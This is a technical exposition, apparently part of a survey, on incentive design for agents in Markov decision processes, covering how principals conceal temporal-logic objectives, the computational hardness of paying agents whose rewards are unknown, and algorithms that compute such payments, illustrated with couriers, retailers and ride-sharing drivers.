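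If the formula is the original one but the agent plans two steps at a time, the principal attains 0.5 with ordinary offers, even though the transitions are random, the agent is not myopic, and the agent may be in $s_0$ at step 3 with either history. In the first round, an agent in $s_0$ at step 2 cannot have visited B, so the principal wants $a_1$ there. By the start of the second round, the principal has seen whether the agent has visited B and can choose the offers for the next two steps accordingly. As in the argument for myopic agents, the principal can adjust its offers to the observed run, but here only between rounds. An agent that plans two steps ahead never has to anticipate an offer whose condition is not yet settled, but one that plans three steps ahead does.

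### How much the agent has to know

When none of this helps, the principal has to make its offers depend on what has already happened. Such contracts are common. A client may promise to pay a builder for painting a wall only if the plaster has dried first, and a café may give a free coffee to customers who have already bought nine. The builder and the customer can plan around these conditions without knowing what the other side ultimately wants.

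The agent in the four-state example needs to know even less than the formula. During the first round, the principal only has to promise "a little over 1 for $a_2$ at step 3, if you have just arrived in $s_0$." An agent that was already in $s_0$ at step 2 has not visited B and will choose $a_1$ without payment. The promise mentions neither B nor C, but it gives the agent the same incentives over these three steps as the full automaton would. The principal therefore has to share only the conditions on the past that affect the agent's earnings within its planning horizon, not the objective itself.

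Such a promise still reveals a lot. The agent knows that it could only have arrived from $s_2$ and that $a_2$ leads to $s_3$, so it can conclude that the principal wants it to pass through $s_2$ before going to $s_3$. It can't tell whether the formula is ◇(B ∧ ◇C) or (¬C U B) ∧ ◇C, but the two are equivalent on this map because the agent can never leave C.

### A principal with hostile aims

Savas and colleagues say they study concealment because the principal may be an adversary. They argue that an agent that knew the principal's aim would reject the offers, because its behaviour would help an enemy, but that it may accept them if it sees only the payments.

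The agent in their model is rewarded only for states and actions, so it cannot object to the principal's aim, and telling it the formula would not change what it does. An agent that refuses to help an enemy would also count it as a loss $D$ if its run satisfied the formula. If it knew the formula, the principal would have to compensate it for that loss as well. Hiding the formula saves the principal that payment and leaves the agent worse off by up to $D$.

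The cheapest payments are poorly suited to this purpose. They give the agent only a tiny bonus over refusing, so a slight suspicion is enough to change its mind. Suppose a courier thinks there is a 1% chance that a well-paid trip will cause it 100 in damage. Its expected loss is 1, far more than the bonus, so it stays at the rest area. A hostile principal would have to pay at least 1 more for the trip and would need to know how suspicious the courier is.

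The conditions for concealment also matter to an agent that wants to protect itself. Refusing every offer that depends on the past would not be enough, because the principal needs no such offers when the environment is predictable or the agent looks only one step ahead.

### Working out the aim from the offers

The formal result is that the agent can respond as intended without being told the formula, but the agent may still work the formula out. For a simple goal, this may take no effort. Since the 2019 method pays for only one action in each state at each step, an agent that reads the full schedule can follow the paid actions from its current state to see where they lead. A robot that plans one step at a time won't do this, but its owner could. The principal can make it harder by announcing only the offers that the agent could use within its planning horizon.

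The agent can also guess what the payments were for from when they stop. For example, a courier's payments might stop soon after it reaches the customer.

The principal could add decoys, which are offers too low to change the agent's choice. They cost nothing, because the principal pays only for actions that the agent takes. For example, the shop could offer a myopic courier 1 for a trip that the courier would take only for more than 2. This may mislead an outsider who doesn't know the courier's preferences, but the courier can see that the offer was never worth taking.

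The agent can also learn about the specification from prices, if it knows that the principal wants to spend as little as possible. Suppose every road is safe, and the shop pays a myopic courier 2 to go to the pick-up point and 2 more to deliver from there. The shop could have paid only 3 for the courier to reach the customer by the back road. It would have done so if it wanted only ◇c, so the courier can infer that the pick-up point matters. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) uses similar reasoning to learn formulas from demonstrations. Its algorithm generates lower-cost runs and uses them to narrow down the formulas that could explain the demonstrations.

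Changes in an agent's behaviour can also show that it is keeping a record of its progress. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, study an observer who watches an agent but sees neither its rewards nor its record. The rewards come from a reward machine, an automaton that gives a reward at each transition. In their running example, a robot has to patrol four rooms in a fixed order, so its best direction from a given cell depends on which room it visited last. If the agent's action probabilities in the same state differ after two different histories, those histories must have led to different automaton states. A program collects all such pairs of histories and searches for the smallest automaton that assigns the two histories in each pair to different states.

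The same reasoning applies to offers. Suppose the shop offers to pay a myopic courier for "go" at the rest area on one visit and for "back road" on the next. The courier's own rewards are the same on both visits, so the shop's record must have changed in between. For an agent that plans further ahead, prices also depend on the step of the round, so it has to compare offers made at the same step. The myopic agent therefore gets the clearest evidence of how the principal's record changes, even though the principal can always withhold the formula from it.

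Recovering the whole objective is harder. Shehab and colleagues prove that if their program knows the agent's policy for long enough histories, it finds either the right machine or one that produces the same behaviour in that environment. They assume a known limit on the number of automaton states and a known labelling of the environment. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) extends the approach to an observer who doesn't know the labels, which is closer to the position of an agent that doesn't know which features of the map the principal cares about. Shehab and colleagues also call learning LTL formulas from example runs inherently ill-posed, since many formulas can fit the same data. But a courier that wants to avoid harm may not need the exact formula if all the candidates call for the same action.

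An agent with a shortlist of suspected aims has an easier task. *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (Pereira, Fuggitti and colleagues, 2023) compares observed behaviour with a given list of temporal-logic goals, in environments where actions can have several outcomes. It reports accurate recognition in six such environments. The observer in that paper sees only part of the other party's behaviour, whereas the agent in the incentive problem sees all its own steps and every offer it receives.

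A principal that expects this kind of analysis can pay for behaviour that fits several aims at once. Hibbard, Savas and colleagues (2019), in *Minimizing the Information Leakage Regarding High-Level Task Specifications*, study the corresponding problem for an agent that hides its own task from an observer. The observer has a list of candidate formulas and keeps those that the agent's policy satisfies with at least a certain probability. It then gives each remaining formula $\varphi_i$ a weight $p_i$ in proportion to that probability. The agent chooses its policy to maximise the observer's uncertainty, measured by the entropy

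$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

while still satisfying its true formula with a required probability.

In an example from Hibbard and colleagues' paper, an agent has to deliver supplies to C, and the observer also considers A and B possible destinations. If the agent goes only to C, the observer is certain and the entropy is 0. If it visits all three places, each gets a weight of one third and the entropy is about 1.58 bits, the highest possible for three candidates. The exact calculation needs a product model that tracks every candidate formula, and the model grows exponentially with the number of formulas. The paper therefore also gives an approximate method that uses lower bounds on the probabilities instead.

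A shop that copied this strategy would have to pay for two extra trips to hide one delivery. The extra trips mislead an observer who applies the averaging rule because that rule ignores what the behaviour costs. A courier that considers the shop's expenses could conclude that the shop either wants all three trips or has something to hide.

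## How hard the problem becomes when the agent's rewards are unknown

So far the shop has known the courier's rewards, either exactly or closely enough that a small margin on each payment covers the error. A margin doesn't help much when couriers want very different things. Savas and colleagues (2020) therefore give the principal only a finite list $\Theta$ of possible agent types, each with a known reward function $R_\theta$. A retailer might build such a list by sorting past customers into groups.

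They call the principal's task the behaviour modification problem. The agent is myopic, and the goal is a set $B$ of target states that it never leaves once it arrives. The offers must lead every type to $B$ with the highest attainable probability $x^\star$. Among such offers, the principal wants those with the lowest expected total for whichever type costs the most:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{\gamma}\quad & \max_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_t(I_t,A_t)\,\Big|\,\theta\Big]\\
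\text{subject to}\quad & A_t\in\arg\max_{a}\big[R_\theta(S_t,a)+\gamma_t(I_t,a)\big]\quad\text{for every type }\theta\text{ and step }t,\\
& \Pr(\text{the run reaches }B\mid\theta)=x^\star\quad\text{for every type }\theta .
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $I_t$ is everything the principal has observed by step $t$: the states so far, its own offers and the agent's actions. Offers are adaptive if they use this history and stationary if they depend only on the current state and action. A principal with a co-safe formula can apply the definition to the product model, but the hardness results hold even for the simplest kind of goal, ◇p.

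The objective counts only the cost of the most expensive type, so the principal has no reason to save money on the others. If one courier would deliver for 2 and another for 5, a schedule that pays both 5 scores the same as one that pays each what it demands.

### Learning from a refusal

Suppose the shop employs one of two couriers on the original map, where the only road to the customer leads through the pick-up point. Both would rather rest than go and would rather return than deliver, but they differ in which part of the trip they dislike more. The table gives the cost of control for each action, leaving out $\varepsilon$.

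| Courier | Going to the pick-up point | Delivering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late riser | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Shy courier | 1 | 4 | 5 |

With stationary offers, the shop must offer 4 for going, or the late riser stays at the rest area. It must also offer 4 for delivering, or the shy courier turns back. It therefore pays 8 to either courier.

With adaptive offers, the shop can start by offering 1 for going. If the courier accepts, it must be the shy one, and the shop offers 4 for delivering. If the courier refuses, the shop has lost only one step and knows the courier is the late riser, so it offers 4 for going and then 1 for delivering. Either way, the shop pays 5, the same as if it had known the type from the start.

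The trick depends on the courier being short-sighted. If a shy courier expected that refusing an offer of 1 for going would raise it to 4, it would refuse, accept the 4 and then return without delivering.

### A safe schedule that is easy to find

A principal that only wants the job done can pay what the most demanding type requires. For each action, Savas and colleagues define the price

$$
C(s,a)=\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\Big(\max_{a'}R_\theta(s,a')-R_\theta(s,a)+\varepsilon\Big).
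$$

An offer of $C(s,a)$ makes $a$ the only best action for every type. The principal computes a policy that reaches $B$ with probability $x^\star$, offers $C(s,a)$ for each action the policy takes, and offers nothing for other actions. Every type then follows this policy. The calculation takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP and the number of types.

The principal can use the linear programs for known rewards to find the cheapest policy at these prices. For the two couriers, that policy costs 8. Apart from the $\varepsilon$ terms, a schedule can cost less only if the types sometimes act differently, because types that always act alike never reveal who they are.

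The saving can be large. Suppose the map has a back road, delivering from the pick-up point costs nothing, and there are two new couriers. The first demands 1 for taking the back road and 100 for going to the pick-up point, and the second demands the reverse. Sending both by the same route costs 100. If the shop offers slightly more than 1 for either route, each courier takes the one for which it demands 1, so each costs about 1.

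A lower bound on the worst-case cost is also easy to compute. It is the largest amount the principal would pay for any single type if it knew the agent's type. That amount is 5 for both the late riser and the shy courier, so the minimum worst-case cost lies between 5 and 8. The hard problem is to find this minimum and the offers that achieve it.

### What "hard" means here

Complexity theory usually works with yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a schedule of offers whose worst-case cost is at most 5?" The class P contains the questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time. NP contains those for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

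Every problem in P is in NP, and every problem in NP is in PSPACE. Nobody has proved that any two of these classes differ, but most researchers believe they do. Savas and colleagues note that P = PSPACE is considered even less likely than P = NP.

A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a fast procedure that turns any instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. A fast algorithm for Y would then also solve X, so Y is at least as hard as X. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. "PSPACE-hard" and "PSPACE-complete" are defined the same way, with PSPACE in place of NP. To prove an incentive problem hard, it is enough to reduce one known hard problem to it, which means expressing each instance of the known problem as a question about payments.

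### Adaptive offers and a game about truth values

The general problem, with adaptive offers, is PSPACE-hard. The proof starts from quantified satisfiability, which asks whether a formula such as

$$\exists x_1\,\forall x_2\,\exists x_3\,\forall x_4\;\big[(x_2\lor x_3)\land(\lnot x_2\lor\lnot x_3)\big]$$

is true. Each bracket joined by "or" is a clause. The question describes a game in which one player sets the odd-numbered variables to true or false, an opponent sets the even-numbered ones, and they take turns in the order of the numbers. The formula is true if the first player can make every clause true whatever the opponent does. In this example the first player wins by setting $x_3$ to the opposite of $x_2$. ($x_1$ and $x_4$ play no part.)

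Savas and colleagues turn the game into an MDP with two parallel tracks. The agent starts on the "unsatisfied" track and passes through the variables in order, but only the "satisfied" track ends in the target.

| In the formula | In the incentive problem |
|---|---|
| A clause | An agent type |
| The first player sets an odd-numbered variable | The principal pays for the action "true" or the action "false" |
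| The opponent sets an even-numbered variable | A fair coin decides |
| A clause becomes true | The type moves to the satisfied track by itself |
| A clause is still false at the end | The type misses the target unless the principal has paid it a very large sum $G$ |

At an odd-numbered variable, every type prefers to stay where it is, and the principal has to pay slightly more than 1 to move it on. After each variable, an agent on the unsatisfied track can switch tracks. It prefers to switch if the value just set makes its clause true. Otherwise it prefers to stay, and only a payment above $G$ would make it switch. A fair coin can replace a hostile opponent because the principal must reach the target with probability 1, so its plan has to work for every sequence of coin flips.

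The example has two types, one for each clause. If the coin makes $x_2$ true, the first type changes tracks. An agent still on the unsatisfied track must be the second type, and the principal pays it to make $x_3$ false. If the coin makes $x_2$ false, the agent left on that track is the first type, and the principal has to pay it to make $x_3$ true. The agent is in the same state in both cases when the principal makes the offer, so the right offer depends on the history.

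Now take a formula with $n$ variables, where $n$ is even. If it is true, the principal follows the first player's winning strategy and makes $n/2$ payments of slightly more than 1, for a total below $n$. If it is false, some sequence of coin flips leaves some clause false, whatever the principal does. The type for that clause then has to receive more than $G$ or miss the target. Each sequence of $n/2$ coin flips has probability $2^{-n/2}$, so with

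$$G=(n+1)\,2^{n/2}$$

the expected cost for this type is at least $n+1$. A worst-case cost of $n$ or less is therefore possible exactly when the formula is true. The number $G$ is huge, but writing it down takes only a little over $n/2$ binary digits, so the translation is still fast.

The proof printed in the 2020 paper differs from this one and needs repair. Two of its actions lead to the wrong tracks, so a type would move to the satisfied track at the first variable that does not make its clause true, and types with false clauses would reach the target without the large payment. The printed proof also describes stationary offers on the unsatisfied track only, although the principal must also move agents along the satisfied track, and the example shows that the principal needs the history. Finally, the paper sets $G=n+1$, which is too small because the cost is an average. With four variables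 and the single clause $x_2\lor x_4$, the formula is false, yet the principal could pay 1 twice and the large sum of 5 in one case out of four, for an average cost of 3.25, which is below the limit of 4. The theorem holds with these points corrected.

The construction closely follows an older one for partially observable MDPs, in which a controller cannot see the full state. The agent's type is like a hidden part of the state that never changes. The theorem gives only a lower bound on the difficulty. Savas and colleagues do not show that the problem is in PSPACE, so it could be harder than every problem in that class.

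### Stationary offers and the travelling salesman

A principal can make its task easier by using a stationary schedule, a table with one number for each state and action, instead of adapting its offers to the history. Given this table, an algorithm can compute in polynomial time how each type behaves, how likely it is to reach the target and how much it costs the principal. The table is therefore a short proof that a low cost is possible, so the problem is in NP. This argument fails for adaptive offers because the principal may need a separate offer for each history, and the number of histories can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

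Savas and colleagues prove that the stationary problem is still NP-complete, even when the outcome of every action is certain. They reduce a version of the travelling salesman problem to it, in which all distances are whole numbers and a detour is never shorter than the direct road. The travelling salesman problem here is to decide whether a path of length at most $K$ can go from a given first city to a given last city and visit every other city exactly once.

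Each city becomes a state, and the last city is the target. There is one agent type for every city except the last. All types prefer to stay put and demand the distance as payment for moving between cities, except on the final move, where they differ. To move to the last city, the type for city X demands the ordinary distance if it leaves from X and $K+1$ if it leaves from any other city. The principal cannot afford $K+1$, so it has to lead each type through that type's own city.

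Here is a small case with four cities W, X, Y and Z on a straight road, one kilometre apart. The agent starts in W, the target is Z, and $K=3$. The principal offers the following amounts, plus tiny extras:

| City | For moving to the next city | For moving straight to Z |
|---|---|---|
| W | 1, to X | 3 |
| X | 1, to Y | 2 |
| Y | 1, to Z | the same move |

The type that belongs to X moves from W to X at a cost of 1 and then straight to Z at a cost of 2, for a total of 3. The other two types also cost 3. If the principal led the agent through Y before X, the type that belongs to X would be the last to leave and would cost 2 + 1 + 2 = 5.

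In general, a path of length at most $K$ gives a schedule that costs at most $K$ plus the extras, because going straight to the last city is never longer than following the rest of the path. The extras have to differ, because if the offers in X exceeded the distances to Y and Z by the same amount, the type that belongs to X would be indifferent between the two cities. The 2020 proof has this tie, which the principal can break by adding $\varepsilon$ to the offer for the next city and $2\varepsilon$ to the offer for Z. Because the extras can push the total slightly above $K$, the limit in the payment question should be $K+\tfrac12$.

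Conversely, suppose a stationary schedule costs at most $K+\tfrac12$ for every type. All types still travelling follow the same route, because their preferences differ only about the final move. No type can pass through a city twice, since under stationary offers it would then repeat the same loop forever. Each type must leave from its own city, so the shared route passes through every city. The last type to leave has visited them all, and the principal has paid it at least the length of the whole path. Since lengths are whole numbers, that path has length at most $K$.

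Each stop on the schedule's route tests for one type. The order of the tests matters because the agent has to travel between them, and finding the best order is the travelling salesman problem.

### One paid action in each state

A principal might also want a schedule that is simple to announce, with at most one paid action in each state. For example, a retailer may discount only purchases above a certain total. Savas and colleagues show that this version of the problem is NP-complete even when each type's reward for an action is the same in every state.

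The proof uses the set cover problem, which asks whether $M$ or fewer sets from a given collection together contain every element of a larger set. Suppose a retailer can send a customer two letters, each advertising one discount, and wants every type of customer to buy something before the letters run out. There are six types, and the three possible discounts appeal to different ones:

| Discount | Types that need only a small discount |
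|---|---|
| Books | 1, 2, 3 |
| Music | 4, 5, 6 |
| Games | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Advertising books and then music brings in all six types. If the retailer starts with games, the most popular discount, types 1 and 6 remain, and no single discount appeals to both. With many types and discounts, choosing discounts that together attract every type is the set cover problem. The elements are the types, the sets are the discounts, and $M$ is the number of letters, which the MDP represents as $M$ states in a row.

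In the construction, a type demands ½ for buying a product that appeals to it and $K+1$ for any other, where $K$ is the number of discounts. A type buys at most once, so if $M$ discounts cover all types, the worst-case cost is slightly more than ½. If they don't, the retailer must pay some type more than $K+1$. The answer to the retailer's problem is therefore either about ½ or more than 4.

This gap makes even a rough answer hard to compute. An algorithm that always came within a factor of five of the minimum would distinguish ½ from 4 and so decide whether the two letters can reach everyone. Replacing $K+1$ with a much larger number rules out much weaker guarantees too, unless P = NP. The same change works in the proof for adaptive offers, since $G$ can be arbitrarily large. The travelling salesman proof creates no such gap, because the best path and the next best may differ by a single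 kilometre.

The retailer's problem is hard because one letter cannot advertise all three discounts. If it could, every type of customer would find a discount they liked, and the first letter would be enough.

### When one type always demands the most

The problem becomes easy again if the list contains a dominant type, one that demands at least as much as any other for every action in every state. In symbols, a type $\theta_d$ is dominant if

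$$
\max_{a'}R_{\theta_d}(s,a')-R_{\theta_d}(s,a)\ \ge\ \max_{a'}R_{\theta}(s,a')-R_{\theta}(s,a)
$$

for every type $\theta$, state $s$ and action $a$. Savas and colleagues prove that the principal can then act as if it knew it was facing $\theta_d$. The proof compares two costs, again leaving out the $\varepsilon$ terms.

Any offers that work for all types also work for the dominant type $\theta_d$, so the worst-case cost is at least what the principal would pay if it knew that the agent was $\theta_d$. The cheapest offers for a known $\theta_d$ pay for one action in each state. Every other type demands no more for that action, so the payment is enough for all of them. All types then take the same actions and cost the same on average, so the worst-case cost is also at most the cost for a known $\theta_d$. The two costs are therefore equal, and the linear programs for known rewards find the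 offers in polynomial time.

In this case, the safe schedule at the prices $C(s,a)$ wastes nothing in the worst case, because the dominant type determines every price. Knowing the type could let the principal pay less when the agent is a milder type, but it would not reduce the amount the principal must be prepared to pay.

The argument works only if the principal offers payment for just one action in each state. The 2020 proof includes the stronger, false claim that any offers that work for the dominant type work for all types. Suppose the shop wants the courier to go to the pick-up point, for which both types demand 2. For a third action, which leads away from the customer for good, the dominant type demands 5 and the milder type 1. If the shop offers 2.1 for going to the pick-up point and 3 for the third action, the dominant type goes to the pick-up point, but the milder type takes the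 third action. Decoy offers cost nothing when the principal knows what the agent wants, but here one keeps the milder type from ever reaching the customer. The theorem still holds because the principal can always drop the offers that the dominant type doesn't take.

A dominant type can exist only if all types share a favourite action in every state. The dominant type demands nothing for its own favourite action, so every other type must also demand nothing for it. This condition is quick to check and often shows that no type is dominant. It is plausible for customers who would all rather not buy and differ only in how stingy they are. It isn't sufficient, because the late riser and the shy courier share their favourite actions and neither dominates the other. If the shop added a third courier that demanded 4 for each action, that courier would be dominant. The worst-case cost would rise from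 5 to 8, and the problem would become easy.

### Budgets make known rewards hard

Incentive problems can be hard even when the principal knows everything about the agent. Zhang and Parkes showed this for a principal with a fixed budget by a reduction from the knapsack problem, representing the packing as a series of decisions by the agent.

The agent reaches the items one at a time and can take or leave each. Taking an item lowers the agent's reward by the item's weight and gives the interested party the item's value, so the interested party has to pay the agent the weight of every item it wants taken. The interested party's budget equals the bag's capacity, so the best behaviour it can pay for corresponds to the best way to pack the bag. The proof scales the amounts to cancel the discounting of later rewards.

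Suppose a shop with a budget of 10 can pay a courier to deliver any of three parcels. The first is worth 9 to the shop, and the courier demands 6 to deliver it. The other two are worth 7 each, and the courier demands 5 for each. The first parcel gives the most value per unit of money, but if the shop pays for it, the remaining 4 is too little for either of the others. Paying for the other two instead brings the shop 14 rather than 9. With three parcels the shop can check every combination, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional parcel.

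Knapsack problems are easy when the weights are small whole numbers, because an algorithm can check every possible total weight. The proof based on knapsack therefore shows hardness only for payments with many digits. The proofs based on set cover and the travelling salesman problem don't depend on large numbers.

If the interested party names one policy in advance, as in the later work of Zhang and colleagues, a linear program finds the incentives. *Optimal Messaging Strategy for Incentivizing Agents in Dynamic Systems* (2025) reports a similar result for a designer that steers agents through messages and its own actions. If the designer has fixed each agent's strategy beforehand, and under certain assumptions about what each party knows, a backward calculation that solves a series of linear programs finds the best messages. In both settings, the designer has already chosen what the agent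 should do, which is the choice that causes the difficulty in the knapsack problem.

### Hidden information on both sides

In the behaviour modification problem, only the type is hidden, and the agent ignores how its actions affect later offers. *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies a more general model in which both sides make private observations, exchange messages and plan ahead over a fixed number of steps. The principal commits to a policy at the start, and the agent responds to maximise its own reward. The general problem includes partially observable MDPs as a special case, so it is PSPACE-hard too.

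The problem becomes manageable if, at the end of each step, both sides learn the state and everything that has happened. The number of possible histories is still exponential, but the algorithm by Gan and colleagues avoids listing them. It works backwards, computing the pairs of future earnings, one for the principal and one for the agent, that some policy could produce. It has to track both because a promise of future earnings can influence what the agent does now. The algorithm approximates these sets of pairs by polygons and finds a policy within any chosen $\epsilon$ of the best one, in time polynomial in $1/\epsilon$.

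Both the principal and the agent need this information. Gan and colleagues note that the problem stays PSPACE-hard if only the principal sees everything. In the behaviour modification problem, the principal is the side that lacks information, because it sees every state and action but is never told the agent's type. If it learned the type after the first step, the linear programs could compute all later offers.

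Simpler policies don't always make such problems easier. They do for Savas and colleagues, whose PSPACE-hard problem becomes NP-complete when offers must be stationary. But Gan and colleagues cite earlier work on a related problem, in which a principal influences an agent through information and the best stationary strategy is hard even to approximate unless the agent is myopic. In their own model, the algorithm efficiently finds policies that depend on the history.

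A shop could also ask the courier for its type. If the shop then promised a self-described late riser 4 for going and 1 for delivering, a shy courier that planned ahead would have a reason to lie. Research on automated mechanism design looks for rules under which agents do best by reporting truthfully. According to Gan and colleagues, Zhang and Conitzer gave a linear program in 2021 that finds optimal rules of this kind over several steps, but its size is exponential in the size of the problem. With several agents, the problem is hard even in a game played once. *Game Implementation* shows that finding the cheapest promises in the worst case is NP-hard with just two players.

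### What this means for a principal with a real problem

A hardness result means that no algorithm is fast on every instance, assuming that the complexity classes differ as expected, but a particular shop's problem may still be easy. The instances in the three proofs are also unusual. They have one type for every clause, city or customer group, so the number of types grows with the problem. With a single type, the problem is in P. None of the proofs shows that it is hard with two or three types, which may be all that a principal can tell apart in its data.

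More realistic assumptions rarely make the problem easier. Savas and colleagues show that an agent with a longer planning horizon is at least as hard to steer as a myopic one, because any myopic problem can be turned into a problem with horizon $N$ by making the agent wait $N-1$ steps before each move. The problem also gets no easier if the principal is unsure of the transition probabilities.

The problem remains hard when the principal minimizes the average cost over types instead of the worst case. With $m$ equally likely types, multiplying $G$ by $m$ in the proof for adaptive offers keeps the average above $n$ whenever the formula is false. A principal may still prefer the average because it reflects savings on undemanding types.

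The principal can find the safe schedule in polynomial time, and that schedule works for every type on its list. However, it cannot count on being able to compute the discount it could get by exploiting the list. Before using hours of computing time to look for a better schedule, the principal can compare the cost of the safe one with the lower bound from known types. For the late riser and the shy courier, even perfect offers would save at most 3 out of 8.

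## Computing and learning payments for an agent with unknown rewards

To pay less than under the safe schedule, the principal has to search for offers that lead different types to act differently. In 2020, Savas and colleagues gave two algorithms for this search, both for stationary offers, but none for adaptive offers. With extra constraints, both algorithms can also handle the version that allows only one paid action in each state.

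### A program with yes-or-no variables

The exact algorithm has a variable $X_\theta(s,a)$ for every type $\theta$, state $s$ and action $a$. It is 1 if that type takes the action under the principal's offers and 0 if it doesn't. The offers $\gamma(s,a)$ are unknowns too. Let $Q_\theta(s,a)=R_\theta(s,a)+\gamma(s,a)$ be what a myopic agent of type $\theta$ gets from the action, including the payment. Two constraints connect the choices to the offers:

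$$
\begin{aligned}
& Q_\theta(s,a)+M\,\big(1-X_\theta(s,a)\big)\ \ge\ Q_\theta(s,a')+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every other action }a',\\
& \sum_a X_\theta(s,a)\ \ge\ 1 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The late riser, for example, demands 4 for going to the pick-up point. If resting is worth 0, going is worth −4 plus the offer. When $X$ is 1 for going, the term with $M$ disappears and the offer must be at least $4+\varepsilon$. When $X$ is 0, the large constant $M$ makes the inequality true whatever the shop offers. Savas and colleagues set $M$ to twice the gap between the largest and smallest rewards plus $2\varepsilon$, which is $8+2\varepsilon$ here. The second constraint makes each type take at least one action in each state, and the $\varepsilon$ in the first constraint prevents it from taking two.

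Every type must also reach the target set $B$ with the highest attainable probability. For this, the program reuses the balance and success constraints from the linear programs for known rewards. Each type has its own counts $\lambda_\theta(s,a)$, and a type can use only the actions it prefers:

$$0\le\lambda_\theta(s,a)\le M'\,X_\theta(s,a).$$

If every outcome is certain, $M'=1$ is enough, because no type can visit a state twice on its way to the target. If outcomes are uncertain, even finding the largest possible count is NP-hard, so Savas and colleagues use a large multiple of the number of states. The program printed in the paper needs a correction because it applies the success constraint to a second set of counts, which can be positive for actions the type doesn't take.

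The remaining variables track the total payments. If a type takes action $a$ in state $s$, its expected cost from there is the offer plus the average expected cost from the next state. The program minimises the largest expected cost from the starting state across all types.

All these constraints are linear and some variables must be 0 or 1, so the problem is a mixed-integer linear program. A solver typically starts by letting those variables take fractional values, which leaves an ordinary linear program. It then picks a fractional variable, tries 0 and 1 separately, and discards any branch that cannot beat the best solution found so far. If the solver finishes, the offers are the cheapest stationary ones to within a chosen tolerance. But there can be $|S|\cdot|A|\cdot|\Theta|$ binary variables, and in the worst case the computing time grows exponentially with their number.

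Zhang and Parkes used similar constraints in 2008 for a single agent that plans ahead. Their version of $Q$ also includes the value of the next state, counting any payments the agent can earn from there on. The constraints stay linear, so the same addition would let the 2020 program handle types that plan $N$ steps ahead, but it would need $N$ times as many states.

### A menu that sorts customers

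Savas and colleagues tested the exact program on a retailer that wants to sell four products to a customer in four visits. The customer buys at most one product per visit and buys nothing without a discount. Each state is the set of products bought so far. There are three types of customer, which differ in which products they see as belonging together:

| Customer type | Products that belong together | Second purchase under the computed offers |
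|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2; 3 and 4 | product 2 |
| 2 | 1 and 3; 2 and 4 | product 3 |
| 3 | 1 and 4; 2 and 3 | product 4 |

On the first visit, the retailer offers slightly more than 1 off product 1 and nothing off the others, and every type accepts. On the second visit, it offers slightly more than 1 off each of the three remaining products. After buying product 1, the first type needs a discount of 1 to buy product 2 but 2 to buy product 3 or 4, so it buys product 2. Each of the other types likewise buys the product that belongs with product 1 for that type.

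If the other types' demands follow the same pattern, discounting a single product on the second visit would cost slightly more than 2, because customers of two of the three types would demand 2 for it. The menu costs only about 1 and also reveals the customer's type. On the third visit, the retailer discounts product 4 for the first two types and product 3 for the third.

Product 1 comes first because it is a low priority for all three types. The first type, for example, would demand 3 for it after buying products 3 and 4.

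These offers are stationary, but the retailer learns from the customer's response because the state records what the customer has bought. When a courier refuses to leave the rest area, the courier's state doesn't change, so the shop has no record of the refusal. A stationary schedule can therefore separate types only if they move to different states. The retailer couldn't offer this menu if it could discount only one product per visit.

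The program had 205 continuous and 112 yes-or-no variables, and a desktop computer solved it in 0.4 seconds. But the number of states doubles with each additional product, so a retailer with 20 products would need more than a million.

### A local search with continuous choices

The faster algorithm replaces each yes-or-no variable with a number $\nu_\theta(s,a)$ between 0 and 1. These numbers add up to 1 over the actions in a state, and they satisfy

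$$\nu_\theta(s,a)\,\big[Q_\theta(s,a)-Q_\theta(s,a')-\varepsilon\big]\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every other action }a'.$$

If $\nu$ is positive for an action, that action must beat all others by at least $\varepsilon$. Only one action can do this, so its $\nu$ is 1. The problem still describes the same choices, but it now contains products of unknowns, which make it non-convex. Unlike in a convex problem, a solution that no small change can improve may not be the best overall.

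The convex-concave procedure deals with the products by writing each as a difference of convex functions, for example

$$xy=\tfrac14(x+y)^2-\tfrac14(x-y)^2 .$$

In each round, the procedure replaces the part that makes a constraint non-convex with a straight-line approximation at the current guess. For $x^2$ and a guess of 3, this is the tangent $6x-9$, which is exact at $x=3$ but gives 15 instead of 16 at $x=4$. The procedure then solves the resulting convex problem and uses the solution as the next guess.

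Because early guesses may violate the constraints, the procedure allows violations but penalizes them more heavily each round. It always stops, and if the violations are practically zero by then, the offers are valid and locally optimal. Otherwise, the principal has to try again from another starting point or use the safe schedule.

A locally optimal payment schedule can cost far more than the best one. Suppose again that one courier demands 1 for the back road and 100 for the pick-up point, and the other demands the reverse. If the shop offers slightly more than 100 for the pick-up point alone, no small change helps. A lower offer loses the first courier, and a tiny offer for the back road attracts neither courier. The shop would have to change both offers by a lot to find the schedule that costs about 1.

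### Moving a driver across Austin

The local search was necessary in the second experiment of the 2020 paper. A ride-sharing company wants a driver to be in a certain part of Austin, Texas, during the rush hour. The map has 54 regions based on zip codes, and the driver can stay or move to a neighbouring region. The company considers three types:

| Driver type | Payment demanded for a move |
|---|---|
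| 1 | the distance $d$ |
| 2 | $2t$, where $t$ is the congestion in the new region on a scale from 1 to 10 |
| 3 | $0.8d+0.2t$ |

All three prefer to stay where they are, so the company cannot tell them apart by watching an unpaid driver. It also has to pay for every move.

The exact program had 1,407 continuous and 937 yes-or-no variables, and it ran out of memory after six hours on a computer with 32 GB. The local search had 64,801 continuous variables and finished after 193 rounds in 1,543 seconds (about 26 minutes). The offers it found bring every type to the target. The first two types take routes close to those they would take if the company knew their type. The third takes quite a different route but still avoids downtown.

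The offers cost at most 1.52 times the optimum. Savas and colleagues obtained this figure by comparing the cost with the lower bound from known types, so the true loss may be smaller. The experiment shows that the local search can handle a map of this size, but not how much money it saves the company, because they don't report what the safe schedule would have cost.

### Learning from how the agent responds

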